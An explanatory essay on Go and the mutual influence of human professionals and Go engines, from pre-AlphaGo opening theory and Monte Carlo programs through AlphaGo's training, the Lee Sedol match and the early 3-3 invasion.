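# How Go professionals and Go engines have learned from each other since AlphaGo

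## Go, its professionals and its programs before AlphaGo

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,000 years ago. Chinese players call it weiqi and Koreans call it baduk. Several hundred professionals, most of them in East Asia, make their living by playing, teaching and studying it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, then one of the strongest players in the world. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that programs stronger than any human have since become ubiquitous in serious study. Players call any program that plays or analyses Go an engine. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee had first learned from records of human games, so knowledge has passed between people and engines in both directions, though not in equal amounts or at the same time.

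### The game

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid of lines, and Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, and neighbouring stones of one colour form a group that shares its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points can never be captured, because an enemy stone on either point would have no liberties and the rules forbid such a move.

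The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, each player then counts their stones on the board and the empty points they have surrounded, which are called territory. Japanese rules count territory and captured stones instead, and nearly always produce the same winner. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, today usually 6.5 or 7.5. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) gives an example of a finished game on a 7 by 7 board. Black has 21 points and White has 28. A komi of 5.5 raises White's score to 33.5, so White wins by 12.5.

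Players of unequal strength can have a close game if the weaker one takes Black and puts handicap stones on the board before White's first move. Nine stones is the usual maximum. Among amateurs, each stone corresponds to a difference of one rank. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller differences between ranks.

Territory is easiest to surround in the corners, where two edges of the board already serve as walls, and hardest in the centre, where a player has to build all four. Games therefore start in the corners and spread along the sides before reaching the middle. The opening lasts roughly the first 50 to 60 moves. A stone near the edge secures points quickly, while one further out secures fewer but has influence, meaning that it helps in later fights and may frame a larger area towards the centre. Players name the corner points by their distance from the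 two edges. A stone on the 4-4 point occupies a corner in one move and faces the centre, but it leaves the opponent room to take the corner by playing underneath it at the 3-3 point, a move called the 3-3 invasion.

A joseki is a standard corner sequence that players consider fair to both sides. A simple one appears in two games in Beheim's data, from 1916 and 2017. With columns lettered from the left (skipping I) and rows numbered from the bottom, White has a stone at D17, a 3-4 point in the upper left corner. Black approaches at D15. White attaches at C15, on the side nearer the edge, and Black blocks at C14. White draws back to C16, Black connects its two stones with D14, and White steps out to E16. White now has the corner, and Black has a sturdy position facing down the left side. Black then extended down that side in both games, to C10 in 1916 and to D10 in 2017. White's points are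 nearly certain, but the value of Black's stones depends on what else is on the left side, so a sequence that is fair in the corner can be a poor choice on the whole board.

Distant stones matter even more in a ladder. The defender extends a stone that has one liberty left, which gives it two. The attacker fills one of them, the defender extends again, and the moves form a diagonal staircase across the board until the chain reaches the edge and is captured. If another of the defender's stones is in the path, the ladder fails and leaves the attacker with many weaknesses. A single stone in the opposite corner can therefore determine whether a joseki that relies on a ladder is sound or ruinous.

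### How professionals built and passed on opening theory

Professional Go in Japan began as a family trade. *Shinfuseki* (Rapley, 2025) describes four houses that drew stipends from the Tokugawa shogunate and whose heads and heirs played each other once a year in Edo castle. The stipends ended when the shogunate fell in 1868, and associations and newspaper sponsors gradually took over. Apprenticeship continued after the houses were gone. Kitani Minoru, a barber's son, began to study under a professional at fourteen and later had dozens of pupils. GoBase lists the champions Cho Chikun and Kobayashi Koichi among them.

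Professionals also studied in groups and usually reviewed a game with their opponent afterwards. Go Seigen, widely considered one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, still held study sessions for top professionals in his eighties. His manager told the interviewer of GoBase's *Go Seigen and Pieter Mioch* that Go Seigen sometimes gave a startling judgement and quietly withdrew it a week later.

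All this relied on the game record, a diagram of the board with the moves numbered in order. Newspapers printed records with commentary, joseki dictionaries collected corner sequences with an evaluation of each, and databases later made the games searchable. Beheim's study uses 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024.

Professionals judged new ideas by argument and results, but reputation also counted. Go Seigen's new variation in the "great avalanche", a long and popular joseki, changed the usual order of moves, and a commentary on Baduk World called it revolutionary and predicted wide use. In 1996 Go Seigen criticised the eighth move of a then fashionable opening. The move had been gaining popularity for years and had a respectable win record, but it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. Beheim takes this as a case of prestige bias, the tendency to copy the judgement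 of eminent people. Alternatively, other professionals may have checked the criticism and found it right. The game records are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

By the early 2010s, the opening repertoire of professionals had become rather narrow. Beheim counts only 256 different pairs of first moves (Black's first and White's reply) in four centuries of games, and the eight most common pairs account for 90 per cent of the games. Diversity by this measure was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's match.

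### The New Opening of 1933

Professionals had overhauled their theory without machines long before AlphaGo. In the summer of 1933 Kitani, then 24, and Go Seigen, a Chinese-born prodigy of 19, stayed at an inn owned by Kitani's in-laws and worked through new ideas for the opening. Orthodox players began at the 3-4, 5-4 or 5-3 point, all of which are nearer to one side of the corner than the other. Kitani and Go Seigen preferred the symmetrical 4-4 and 3-3 points, and sometimes the very centre of the board. Kitani's favourite formation was a row of three stones, two on neighbouring 4-4 points and one midway between them. In that autumn's ranking tournament Go Seigen won every game he played and Kitani lost once. A book on the method followed in January 1934 and, according to Rapley, reportedly sold a hundred thousand copies.

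One motive was to overcome White's disadvantage. Komi became standard only in the early 1950s, so in 1933 White got no compensation for moving second, and the two players had White more often as they rose in rank. Go Seigen told GoBase in 1999 that because a joseki splits the corner evenly, a series of them leaves Black's initial advantage intact: "It is almost as if josekis are specially for Black." White needed something faster, and a 4-4 or 3-3 stone settles a corner in one move where a 3-4 stone needs two. Rapley interprets the writings of 1933 and 1934 as justifying the approach by balance, with all the stones working together, and holds that talk of speed and the centre became dominant later. Neither account is a reliable record of what the two players thought at the time, since the interview took place 66 years afterwards and a journalist, Yasunaga Hajime, seems to have written most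 of the book.

The famous test of the new opening style was a newspaper match between Go Seigen and Hon'inbō Shūsai, head of the last great house. Go Seigen, playing Black, put his first three stones on a 3-3 point, a 4-4 point and the centre. The game lasted from October 1933 to January 1934, and Shūsai won by two points. The result was weak evidence about the opening, because Shūsai could adjourn whenever he liked and think at home. On one day he stopped after two moves had been played. There is also a long-standing claim that one of his pupils found the decisive move 160. Go Seigen's and Kitani's victories were no better as evidence. When a magazine surveyed leading professionals in March 1934, almost all of them thought it too early to judge the new style, and many attributed the pair's results to their strength as players. Two of Shūsai's pupils later published a book against the style,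 which used much the same kind of diagram as the book in its favour but reached the opposite conclusions, and no one was strong enough to settle the disagreement.

After the revolution, the 4-4 point and, to a lesser extent, the 3-3 point entered the ordinary repertoire, while the 5-5 point and the opening move in the centre fell out of use. The 3-4 point remained in use throughout, and Kitani himself began with two of them against Shūsai in 1938. The 4-4 point was already common before the revolution. White opened a corner there in about a quarter of the tournament games Rapley examined from the spring of 1933. He thinks the revolution's most lasting effect was a greater freedom to experiment.

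### Programs before AlphaGo

A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a formula, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best option. Both the search and the scoring are harder in Go. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives a choice of about 200 moves per turn, against 37 in chess, and a game length of about 300 turns, against 57. Scoring was the bigger obstacle. Counting pieces gives a usable estimate in chess, but in Go one side's territory is often offset by the other's better strategic position, and the best known formulas judged positions at a beginner's level. Professionals could not supply the missing formula because, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), they could not articulate what makes a position good precisely enough to code.

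The programmers of the 1980s and 1990s wrote what Go knowledge they could into their programs by hand. A typical program had a module for reading ladders, several thousand hand-made patterns and a book of joseki. Progress was slow, as Couëtoux and colleagues show through yearly exhibition games against three young players, often student professionals. A program first won with a 17-stone handicap in 1991 and with 11 stones in 1997, but by 2000 none had won with nine.

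In 1993 Bernd Brügmann had a program evaluate moves by playing random games instead of using a formula. It played many games from a position to the end, where counting is easy, and rated each move by how often it led to a win. The results were weak, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), not much happened for ten years. In 2006 programmers added a search tree to the random games, and the first programs of this kind, Sylvain Gelly's MoGo and Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone, soon overtook the older ones.

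Monte Carlo tree search, as the method is called, repeats four steps for as long as time allows. The program descends through the tree of positions it has already stored, choosing the highest-scoring move at each. When it runs off the edge of the tree it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves, a playout. It then adds the result to the record of every position it passed through, and finally stores one new position. The score that guides the descent, in the version known as UCT, is

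score = W/N + C × √(log T / N)

where N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W the number of those that the player won, T the total for all moves in the position, and C a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Gelly and colleagues draw a small tree in which Black has three moves, with records of 0 wins in 1 simulation, 6 in 7 and 2 in 3. With C set to 1 the scores come to about 1.55, 1.44 and 1.56, so the next simulation goes to the third move although the second has the best record. With C at 0.5 it goes to the second.

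The simulated games were only partly random, and programs also used human knowledge to choose moves. MoGo chose its playout moves from a small set that hand-written patterns recommended. Inside the tree, it favoured moves that experts had often played in similar local shapes, according to a database of their games. Coulom tuned the weights of his patterns to predict masters' moves. Programmers mostly used this knowledge to favour moves rather than to forbid them, so the search could still find the occasional good move with a bad shape. Adding knowledge did not always help, however. Couëtoux and colleagues report that stronger playouts did not necessarily make a stronger program, and that keeping the playouts balanced between Black and White mattered more.

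The handicaps programs needed to beat professionals fell quickly. In 2008 MoGo beat Kim Myungwan (8 dan) with nine stones, and Crazy Stone beat Aoba Kaori (4 dan) with eight and then with seven. In 2009 MoGo beat Zhou Junxun (9 dan), a winner of major tournaments, with seven. Zen, a Japanese program, beat Aoba with six in 2010. In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki (9 dan) with five stones and then with four, and a year later Crazy Stone beat Ishida Yoshio (9 dan) with four. These were single games, so they show the trend more reliably than the programs' exact strength. A four-stone handicap is still a wide gap.

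### Reading an engine's output

A Monte Carlo program estimates who is winning from the games it simulates during its search. If Black won nine of twelve simulated games, Black's win rate is 75 per cent. Later engines use neural networks for the estimate, and many also give a points lead, which is the expected winning margin after komi.

In an invented position sixty moves into a game, with Black to play, the engine gives Black a 56 per cent win rate and a lead of 0.8 points if Black plays its top-ranked move. For the move Black actually chose, it gives 44 per cent and a deficit of 0.7 points. Black's choice therefore lowered the win rate by 12 percentage points and the estimated score by 1.5 points. Such losses, calculated against the engine's top-ranked move, are the usual measure of move quality, with a smaller loss indicating a better move.

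The win rate does not change in proportion to the lead in points. A lead of 1.5 points is a slight edge after sixty moves but close to a certain win when only a few small boundary plays remain. A player who is 30 points ahead can lose five of them with hardly any effect on the win rate. The percentage also refers to a game the engine would play against itself, so a position it rates at 60 per cent may be the harder one for a human to play.

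### Co-learning

Researchers who staged matches between people and programs were using the term "co-learning" by 2017. In *Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe an event in Banff, Canada, where the engine DeepZenGo won all seven of its games against three professionals without a handicap, while amateurs won eight games against a weaker program running on modest hardware. They concluded that the strong engine could coach professionals and that the weak one could learn from amateurs. One of the professionals, Chou Chun-Hsun (9 dan), had taken part in such events since 2008 and had advised the programmers, but he said "I am advised now instead."

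His remark describes a reversal of roles, which falls short of mutual learning. *A GFML-based Robot Agent for Human and Machine Cooperative Learning* (2019) announced a competition under the same label, but that also falls short, because the competition was meant to test whether machines could teach people. Co-learning in a stricter sense requires each side to change its play because of what it takes from the other. This excludes matches in which both sides only show their strength and programs that improve only because they run on faster hardware.

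People have given engines game records, advice, features designed by programmers (such as a ladder reader) and test positions that expose a fault. Couëtoux and colleagues show one such position, in which the program Fuego misses the only winning move. As a shortcut, Fuego credited a move with the results of every simulation in which it occurred, early or late, and this move is good if played immediately but terrible a little later. Engines can give people moves to copy, evaluations of positions and tools for studying their own games. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *AI*, the abstract of a talk by a former professional, the moves included old techniques that had fallen out of favour until AlphaGo revived them. Before 2016 professionals had little reason to seek such help from engines, since a program that needed a four-stone handicap to beat them was not a reliable guide to opening play.

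## What AlphaGo learned from human games, 2014 to 2016

In March 2013 Crazy Stone still needed four handicap stones to beat a professional, but in October 2015 AlphaGo beat one without a handicap. Between those games, programmers had largely stopped describing good moves by hand and had begun to train neural networks on human games. A neural network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds it examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the output closer to the right answer. In Go, the examples were positions from recorded games, and the right answer was the move the human had played.

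### Predicting human moves

Before it built AlphaGo, DeepMind had a network that predicted human players' moves. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) used 160,000 games from KGS, a server where people play Go online. The games supplied 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move that followed. Given a position, the network assigned every point on the board a probability of being the next move, which makes it a policy network. Each of its twelve layers applied small filters, 5 by 5 or 3 by 3 points, across the whole board, so a filter that responded to a shape in one corner responded to it everywhere.

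The researchers tested the network on 2 million positions kept out of its training. Its most probable move matched the human player's in 55 per cent of them, compared with 35 and 39 per cent for some of the strongest programs of the time. Aja Huang, the second author and a 6 dan amateur, tried the same task and scored 52 per cent, plus or minus six points. In 94 per cent of the positions, the human player's move was among the network's ten most probable, so a search that considered only those ten would rarely miss a move that a good player would make.

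Networks that predicted moves more accurately also played better. A small three-layer network with 37.5 per cent accuracy won 3 per cent of its games against GNU Go, a program of the older, hand-written type, while the twelve-layer network won 97 per cent. Both networks played the most probable move without looking ahead. The twelve-layer network won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, a good Monte Carlo program running 100,000 simulations per move.

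The human players' strength mattered too. KGS had many more games by lower dan players than by higher ones, so a network trained on all of them would mostly imitate the weaker players. Discarding those games would have removed most of the data, so Maddison and colleagues kept them and added the player's rank to the input. Against a fixed opponent, the network won 68 per cent of its games with the rank set to 9 dan and 49 per cent with it set to 1 dan.

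AlphaGo's thirteen-layer policy network learned from human games played on KGS, an online Go server. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) gives the players' ranks as 6 to 9 dan, which are amateur ranks on KGS. Some later accounts, such as *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), misleadingly call the games professional. Professional theory reached AlphaGo mostly indirectly, through amateurs who had studied it.

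The training rule was simple:

change in weights ∝ gradient of log p(a | s)

Here s is the position, a is the move the human chose, and p(a | s) is the probability the network gave that move. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. Training took three weeks and 340 million steps. The finished network predicted 57 per cent of human moves. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) compare this with an earlier record of 44 per cent, set by another group's smaller network. The finished network improved on DeepMind's own 2014 result by two percentage points.

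AlphaGo's programmers also put human knowledge into the network's input. According to *Learning to Play*, the input consisted of 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers. Besides the stones, these recorded such things as the liberties of each group, the liberties it would have after a move, the number of stones a move would capture, and whether a move would fill one of the player's own eyes (the enclosed points that keep a group alive). For two of the grids, ordinary code worked out whether a move would capture stones in a ladder or let them escape from one. This was sensible because information can travel only about 13 points through a stack of filters that size, and a ladder may cross the whole board. Without the hand-designed features, with just the stones and the order of recent moves as input, prediction accuracy fell only from 57 to 55.7 per cent, but even small gains in accuracy made a clear difference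 to playing strength.

### Self-play and the value network

A network that predicts strong amateurs perfectly would still play like a strong amateur. DeepMind therefore made a copy of the policy network and let it improve by playing against earlier versions of itself. The opponent for each game came at random from a pool of these versions, so that the network could not specialise in beating one of them. The new training rule differed from the old one by a single factor:

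change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a | s)

The move a now came from the network's own game, and z was +1 if the player who made it won and −1 if that player lost. Training made every move by the winner more probable and every move by the loser less probable. Winners also make bad moves, but over many games the errors tend to cancel out. In one day the network played 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. Afterwards it beat the imitating network in 80 per cent of their games. Still without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, where the imitating network of 2014 had won 11 per cent.

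Programmers had long wanted a formula for judging who was ahead in an unfinished game. DeepMind built the value network to do this. It took a position and returned a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). DeepMind first trained it on the KGS collection, labelling each position with the result of its game, but the network overfitted, meaning that it did well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes the problem to the strong correlation between successive positions. The 160,000 games contain about 184 positions each, and neighbouring positions differ by one stone but carry the same label. A network can therefore do well in training by memorising games and their results, without learning what makes a position good. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) also cites the limited supply of expert games.

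Self-play removed both difficulties. The stronger policy network played 30 million new games against itself, and the value network learned from only one position per game, so it had no whole game to memorise. Human games influenced the value network's judgements only indirectly, through the self-play network's starting weights.

### How the search chose a move

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo tree search of the earlier programs, but changed the score that guides each simulation down the tree. *Learning to Stop* (2020) sets out the rule in the form that DeepMind's later programs used, and AlphaGo's was of the same type. In position s, the simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

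Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, between −1 and +1.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move.
- Σ N(s,b) is the total number of simulations for all moves b in the position.
- c is a constant that determines how much the second term counts. AlphaGo used 5.

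The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. The older UCT formula had a similar bonus, but AlphaGo's is proportional to P, so the search spends most of its early effort on moves that strong amateurs would consider. The policy network guided the search so well that AlphaGo could drop several features of earlier programs, including the book of stored openings and the shortcut that had misled Fuego.

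When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it in two ways and mixed the results. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives the formula:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

The value network supplied v, and z was the result, +1 or −1, of a playout to the end of the game. DeepMind set the weight λ to 0.5, so v and z counted equally. The playouts used a much smaller policy network, also trained on human games. It looked only at small local patterns and predicted far fewer human moves, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the large network.

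Suppose a position has received 100 simulations, spread over three moves, and many other moves with tiny probabilities remain untried. The square root of 100 is 10, so the bonus for each move is 50 × P / (1 + N).

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 59 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.30 | 39 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The next simulation follows C because its first two results were good, even though the policy network gives it one-fiftieth of A's probability. Suppose the value network rates the new position at 0.1 and the playout ends in a loss. Then V is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.45, and the average for C falls to (0.40 + 0.40 − 0.45) / 3, or about 0.12. With its reduced bonus, C now scores 0.24, and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

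By contrast, an untried move with a probability of one in ten thousand scores only 0.005 after 100 simulations, if its Q starts at zero. Its bonus would not reach 0.5 until the position had received a million simulations. The search can favor a move that humans rarely play, but only after trying it.

### Why the weaker network served the search better

DeepMind now had two large policy networks, and the one trained by self-play was clearly stronger. Yet AlphaGo played better when P came from the network that imitated humans. The value network, however, learned better from games played by the stronger network.

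DeepMind's January 2016 paper in *Nature* attributed this to humans choosing from a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play network concentrates on the single move it rates best. Under the formula, if P is 0.97 for one move and almost nothing for the rest, the search hardly examines the alternatives, so it doesn't correct the network when its first choice is wrong. If the network instead divides its probability among five plausible moves, the search can compare them. For guiding the search, it therefore matters more that the network rarely leaves out the best move than that it is right on average.

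This is plausible, but it was a conjecture. *Learning to Play* still calls the result surprising and recommends more research into the reasons. The variety may have come from the data as much as from any individual's way of thinking, since the KGS games were played by many people with different tastes and levels, and a network that predicts all of them has to assign probability to many different moves. In either case, human games gave AlphaGo a broad sense of which moves were worth considering, which its own early self-play did not.

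### Fan Hui, opponent and adviser

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional and three-time European champion, at DeepMind's headquarters in London. It won all five games, the first by two and a half points and the others when Fan resigned. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until the *Nature* paper appeared three months later. Silver and Hassabis reported that the program had also lost only one of about 500 games against other engines.

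According to the website Neuron Makers, DeepMind then hired Fan to help test the program before its next match, and he played hundreds of games against it. It is hard to establish what AlphaGo gained from him. DeepMind attributed the program's progress between the two matches to better networks, a better search and faster hardware. A tester can show engineers where a program is weak, but AlphaGo's design meant that the improvement had to come through training.

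By July 2016 Fan was also explaining AlphaGo to other players. The American Go E-Journal (2016) covered his talk at the European Go Congress, where he described the program as a perfect teacher. He was representing DeepMind, so his enthusiasm was not entirely independent. The company was about to publish commentaries on AlphaGo's games, including some it had played against itself. Fan was thus the first professional to help both AlphaGo learn from human players and human players learn from AlphaGo.

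### The match with Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent, with 18 international titles, but the program had also improved. In DeepMind's tests, the new version could give the London version a handicap of three to four stones and still win more than half the games. These games were between versions of the same program, and DeepMind warned against taking the result as a measure of strength against people.

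The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. It consisted of five games without a handicap, played under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5, and each player had two hours followed by three one-minute countdown periods (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). The prize was a million dollars. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, and all five ended in resignation.

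Lee changed his approach between games. In the first, he made aggressive moves to unsettle the program, but AlphaGo fought back. In the second, according to the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk (9 dan), he played safe. Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan who commentated in English, thought that Lee returned to his natural style only in the third game. In that game, Lee started and lost a large ko fight, in which both sides keep recapturing at the same point. The fifth game was close until late, even though AlphaGo made what Redmond considered a mistake at move 48.

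Some professionals felt the effects immediately. Song Taegon (9 dan) said after the fourth game that people had begun to rethink moves they had considered bad. Kim Seongryong (9 dan), another commentator, felt his own play had improved within a week. Redmond expected AlphaGo to become a major study tool once professionals could use it at home. These are impressions from an exciting week, but they show that professionals saw AlphaGo as a source of ideas before any of them had a copy.

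### Move 37 of game two

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common against stones on the third line, but this one was on the fifth line, against a white stone on the fourth. Professionals had learned to avoid that exchange because it gives the opponent a lot of territory along the side in return for influence that may never be worth as much. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake.

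Google wrote that move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human", in a post quoted by the website History of Information. The number came from the program's model of human play, trained on the KGS games. It estimated how often a strong player would choose that point, not how likely AlphaGo was to choose it or how likely it was to be good. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page now gives the figure as the chance of the move "being used", which blurs this distinction. The estimate cannot be very exact, because a position at move 37 hardly ever occurs twice and there is nothing to check it against. But it was so low that someone picking an empty point at random, with 36 stones on the board, would have chosen this one about thirty times as often.

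AlphaGo therefore chose the move despite what it had learned from human games. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that *P* was tiny, so the move's average result in the search must have been very good to outweigh it. That average came from the playouts and from the value network, which had learned from self-play. Human games had guided where the search looked first, but most of the evaluation behind the final choice came from self-play.

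It is less clear how much the move contributed to the win. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls it decisive and says the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Opinions were less settled in 2016. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report describes move 37 as apparently the turning point, but also quotes Hassabis as saying the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead late in the game. Yoo blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in his countdown periods.

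### Move 78 of game four

AlphaGo, again Black, had a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Lee then played move 78 at L11, a wedge between black stones near the centre. AlphaGo replied badly, its position collapsed, and it resigned after move 180. Google put the chance of this move at one in ten thousand, the same figure it gave for move 37.

This figure helps explain why AlphaGo had not prepared for the wedge. A search that gives a reply almost no probability spends almost no time on it, so the program could enter a position where that reply was dangerous. The figure does not explain AlphaGo's next move, because once the stone was on the board its probability no longer mattered and AlphaGo had time to look for an answer. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that Hassabis, in a message, placed the mistake at move 79.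 The program's estimate of its chances did not drop until about eight moves later.

Aja Huang offered two possible reasons in a lecture at Leiden on 29 June 2016. One was the horizon effect, in which the search stopped before reaching a refutation deep in the tree. The other was a weakness of the value network, which had seen too few similar positions in training. He put question marks after both. The two may well be connected, because a search that stops too early depends on the value network to judge the position it has reached. That network learned from 30 million self-play games, which derived from human ones, so a kind of move that was rare on KGS could also have been rare in its training.

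Professionals soon doubted that Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 worked. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next day Redmond had reviewed the game and become convinced that it did not. DeepMind's engineers, who were still trying to understand what had happened, went through the key points with him after the game and again at breakfast. L10 is generally given as the better reply for AlphaGo. Commentators quoted in the forum thread *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* thought that the wedge fails to L10, but might have worked if Lee had played G11 first.

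Analysis with later engines supports the sceptics. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with KataGo, an engine much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, and found that Black keeps a comfortable lead after move 78. An amateur's experiment with Leela Zero, another later engine, is weaker evidence, because the engine ran five million simulations without trying the wedge and so did not refute it. The move probably loses against best play, but it was not a bad choice, since Lee was behind and a sound but simple move would most likely have lost too, only more slowly. One player in the thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* argues that Lee was looking for the best move he could find rather than setting a trap.

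Huang also said in Leiden that DeepMind had fixed the problem, though the evidence for this remark is second-hand. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) covers the lecture but describes only the program's general design. The remark comes from a forum thread, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover, where another member, yoyoma, summarised the video. By this account, the then-current version found the correct reply to move 78, mostly because of further training rather than a specific change to the program. Fixing one position does not establish that the underlying weakness was gone, and an audience member asked how many similar weaknesses the network still had.

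Someone else asked whether the human training data had influenced AlphaGo's openings too much. Huang replied that DeepMind had not yet trained a network from scratch without human games. DeepMind published one, AlphaGo Zero, the following year.

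## How professional openings changed, 2016 to 2019

After the match in Seoul, professionals had the records of five games and some commentary from DeepMind, but no copy of AlphaGo. Over the next 21 months, DeepMind made much more of AlphaGo's play public: 60 fast online games, a match in China, 50 games against itself and finally a library of openings with win rates. Until that library appeared, players mostly knew which moves AlphaGo had chosen but not how it rated the alternatives, so they had to work out the reasons for its moves themselves.

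### The Master games and the Wuzhen match

At the end of December 2016, an account named Master began beating top professionals on Tygem, a Korean Go server. American Go E-Journal's *Is AlphaGo the Master?* (2017) reports 30 straight wins on Tygem, including four against Park Junghwan and two against Ke Jie, the leading players of South Korea and China. Master then moved to another server and kept winning. The professionals it beat also included the world champions Gu Li and Shi Yue, according to *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017). On 4 January 2017, Hassabis announced that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. Master finished with 60 wins and no losses. CGTN's *Who's next?* counts a 61st game, which ended in a draw when a connection dropped.

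The games were very fast, with a time limit of three 20-second periods, according to a list of AlphaGo material at the University of Alberta. At that pace nobody could work out a good answer to an unfamiliar move, so the score is a poor guide to how professionals would have done with time to think. The game records were more useful because players could study them for as long as they liked.

Some players took the defeats as evidence that the whole Go tradition was flawed. Ke Jie, then 19, wrote online that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in HPCwire's *Humans Beware, There's a New Alpha Dog on the Go Block*, 2017). Gu Li wrote that AlphaGo had overturned professionals' control and judgement of the game (Fortune, 2017). Others found the games liberating. Zhou Ruiyang (9 dan) felt that "no move is impossible to play anymore", and Shi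 Yue (9 dan) said that AlphaGo had brought many new elements to Go. Both remarks come from *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), which DeepMind published to promote its next event and which was therefore unlikely to include more pessimistic remarks.

That event took place in Wuzhen, China, from 23 to 27 May 2017. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost all three games of his match. He lost the first by half a point, but AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and gave up points freely when it was ahead, so the small margin doesn't show that the game was close. DeepMind's *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* also describes a game between AlphaGo and a team of five professionals, and a "pair Go" game in which two professionals each alternated moves with an AlphaGo partner.

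Ke Jie had prepared by studying AlphaGo's style. With his second stone of the first game, he took a 3-3 point in an empty corner, a move that *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes as rare among human players and one that AlphaGo often played. *Moves to Unique Game* (Kierulf, 2017) compares the first two games with GoGoD, a collection of almost 90,000 professional game records. One game had reached a position not seen in any earlier game by move 5, and the other had done so by move 7. Half the games in the collection don't become unique until about move 11 or 12.

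DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after Wuzhen and published 50 games between copies of the program, ten a day. Unlike the Master games, these used full-length time limits. DeepMind had shown some of them to professionals during the event. Shi Yue said they were how he imagined "games from far in the future".

### The early 3-3 invasion

The best-known change is in how Black plays against a white stone on a 4-4 point with no other stones nearby. Black can approach it from the outside or invade the corner at the 3-3 point. Before 2017, professionals almost always approached in the opening. Lin writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (2017) that they would have ridiculed an invasion so early. Players invaded only when no approach was good, for instance when White already had stones along both sides.

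With the white stone at D4, one common form of the textbook sequence begins like this:

1. Black invades at C3, and White blocks at D3.
2. Black extends to C4, and White bends round in front at C5.
3. Black plays B5, and White extends to C6.
4. Black connects at B4, and White closes a gap in the wall at D5.
5. Black plays D2, and White blocks at E2.
6. Black connects at C2, and White protects at F3.

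Black now has eight to ten points in the corner. White has a wall with no obvious weakness, facing up the left side, along the bottom and towards the centre. Those areas are still open early in the game, so the wall can help almost anywhere, while the corner will never be worth much more than it is now. Teachers therefore had good reason to condemn the early invasion.

AlphaGo left out the last two pairs of moves, at C2, D2, E2 and F3. Baker and Fan explain that without them Black's corner is slightly less secure, but Black can still escape along the left side or play the missing moves later, and White cannot prevent both with one move. In return, White doesn't get the stones at E2 and F3, which would have made the lower end of the wall solid. Lin calls this a blind spot in Go theory, because everyone who learned the joseki played the final exchanges automatically. He adds that players still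 considered the wall from the full sequence far superior to the corner, so they had judged that sequence correctly but wrongly assumed that an invasion had to end that way.

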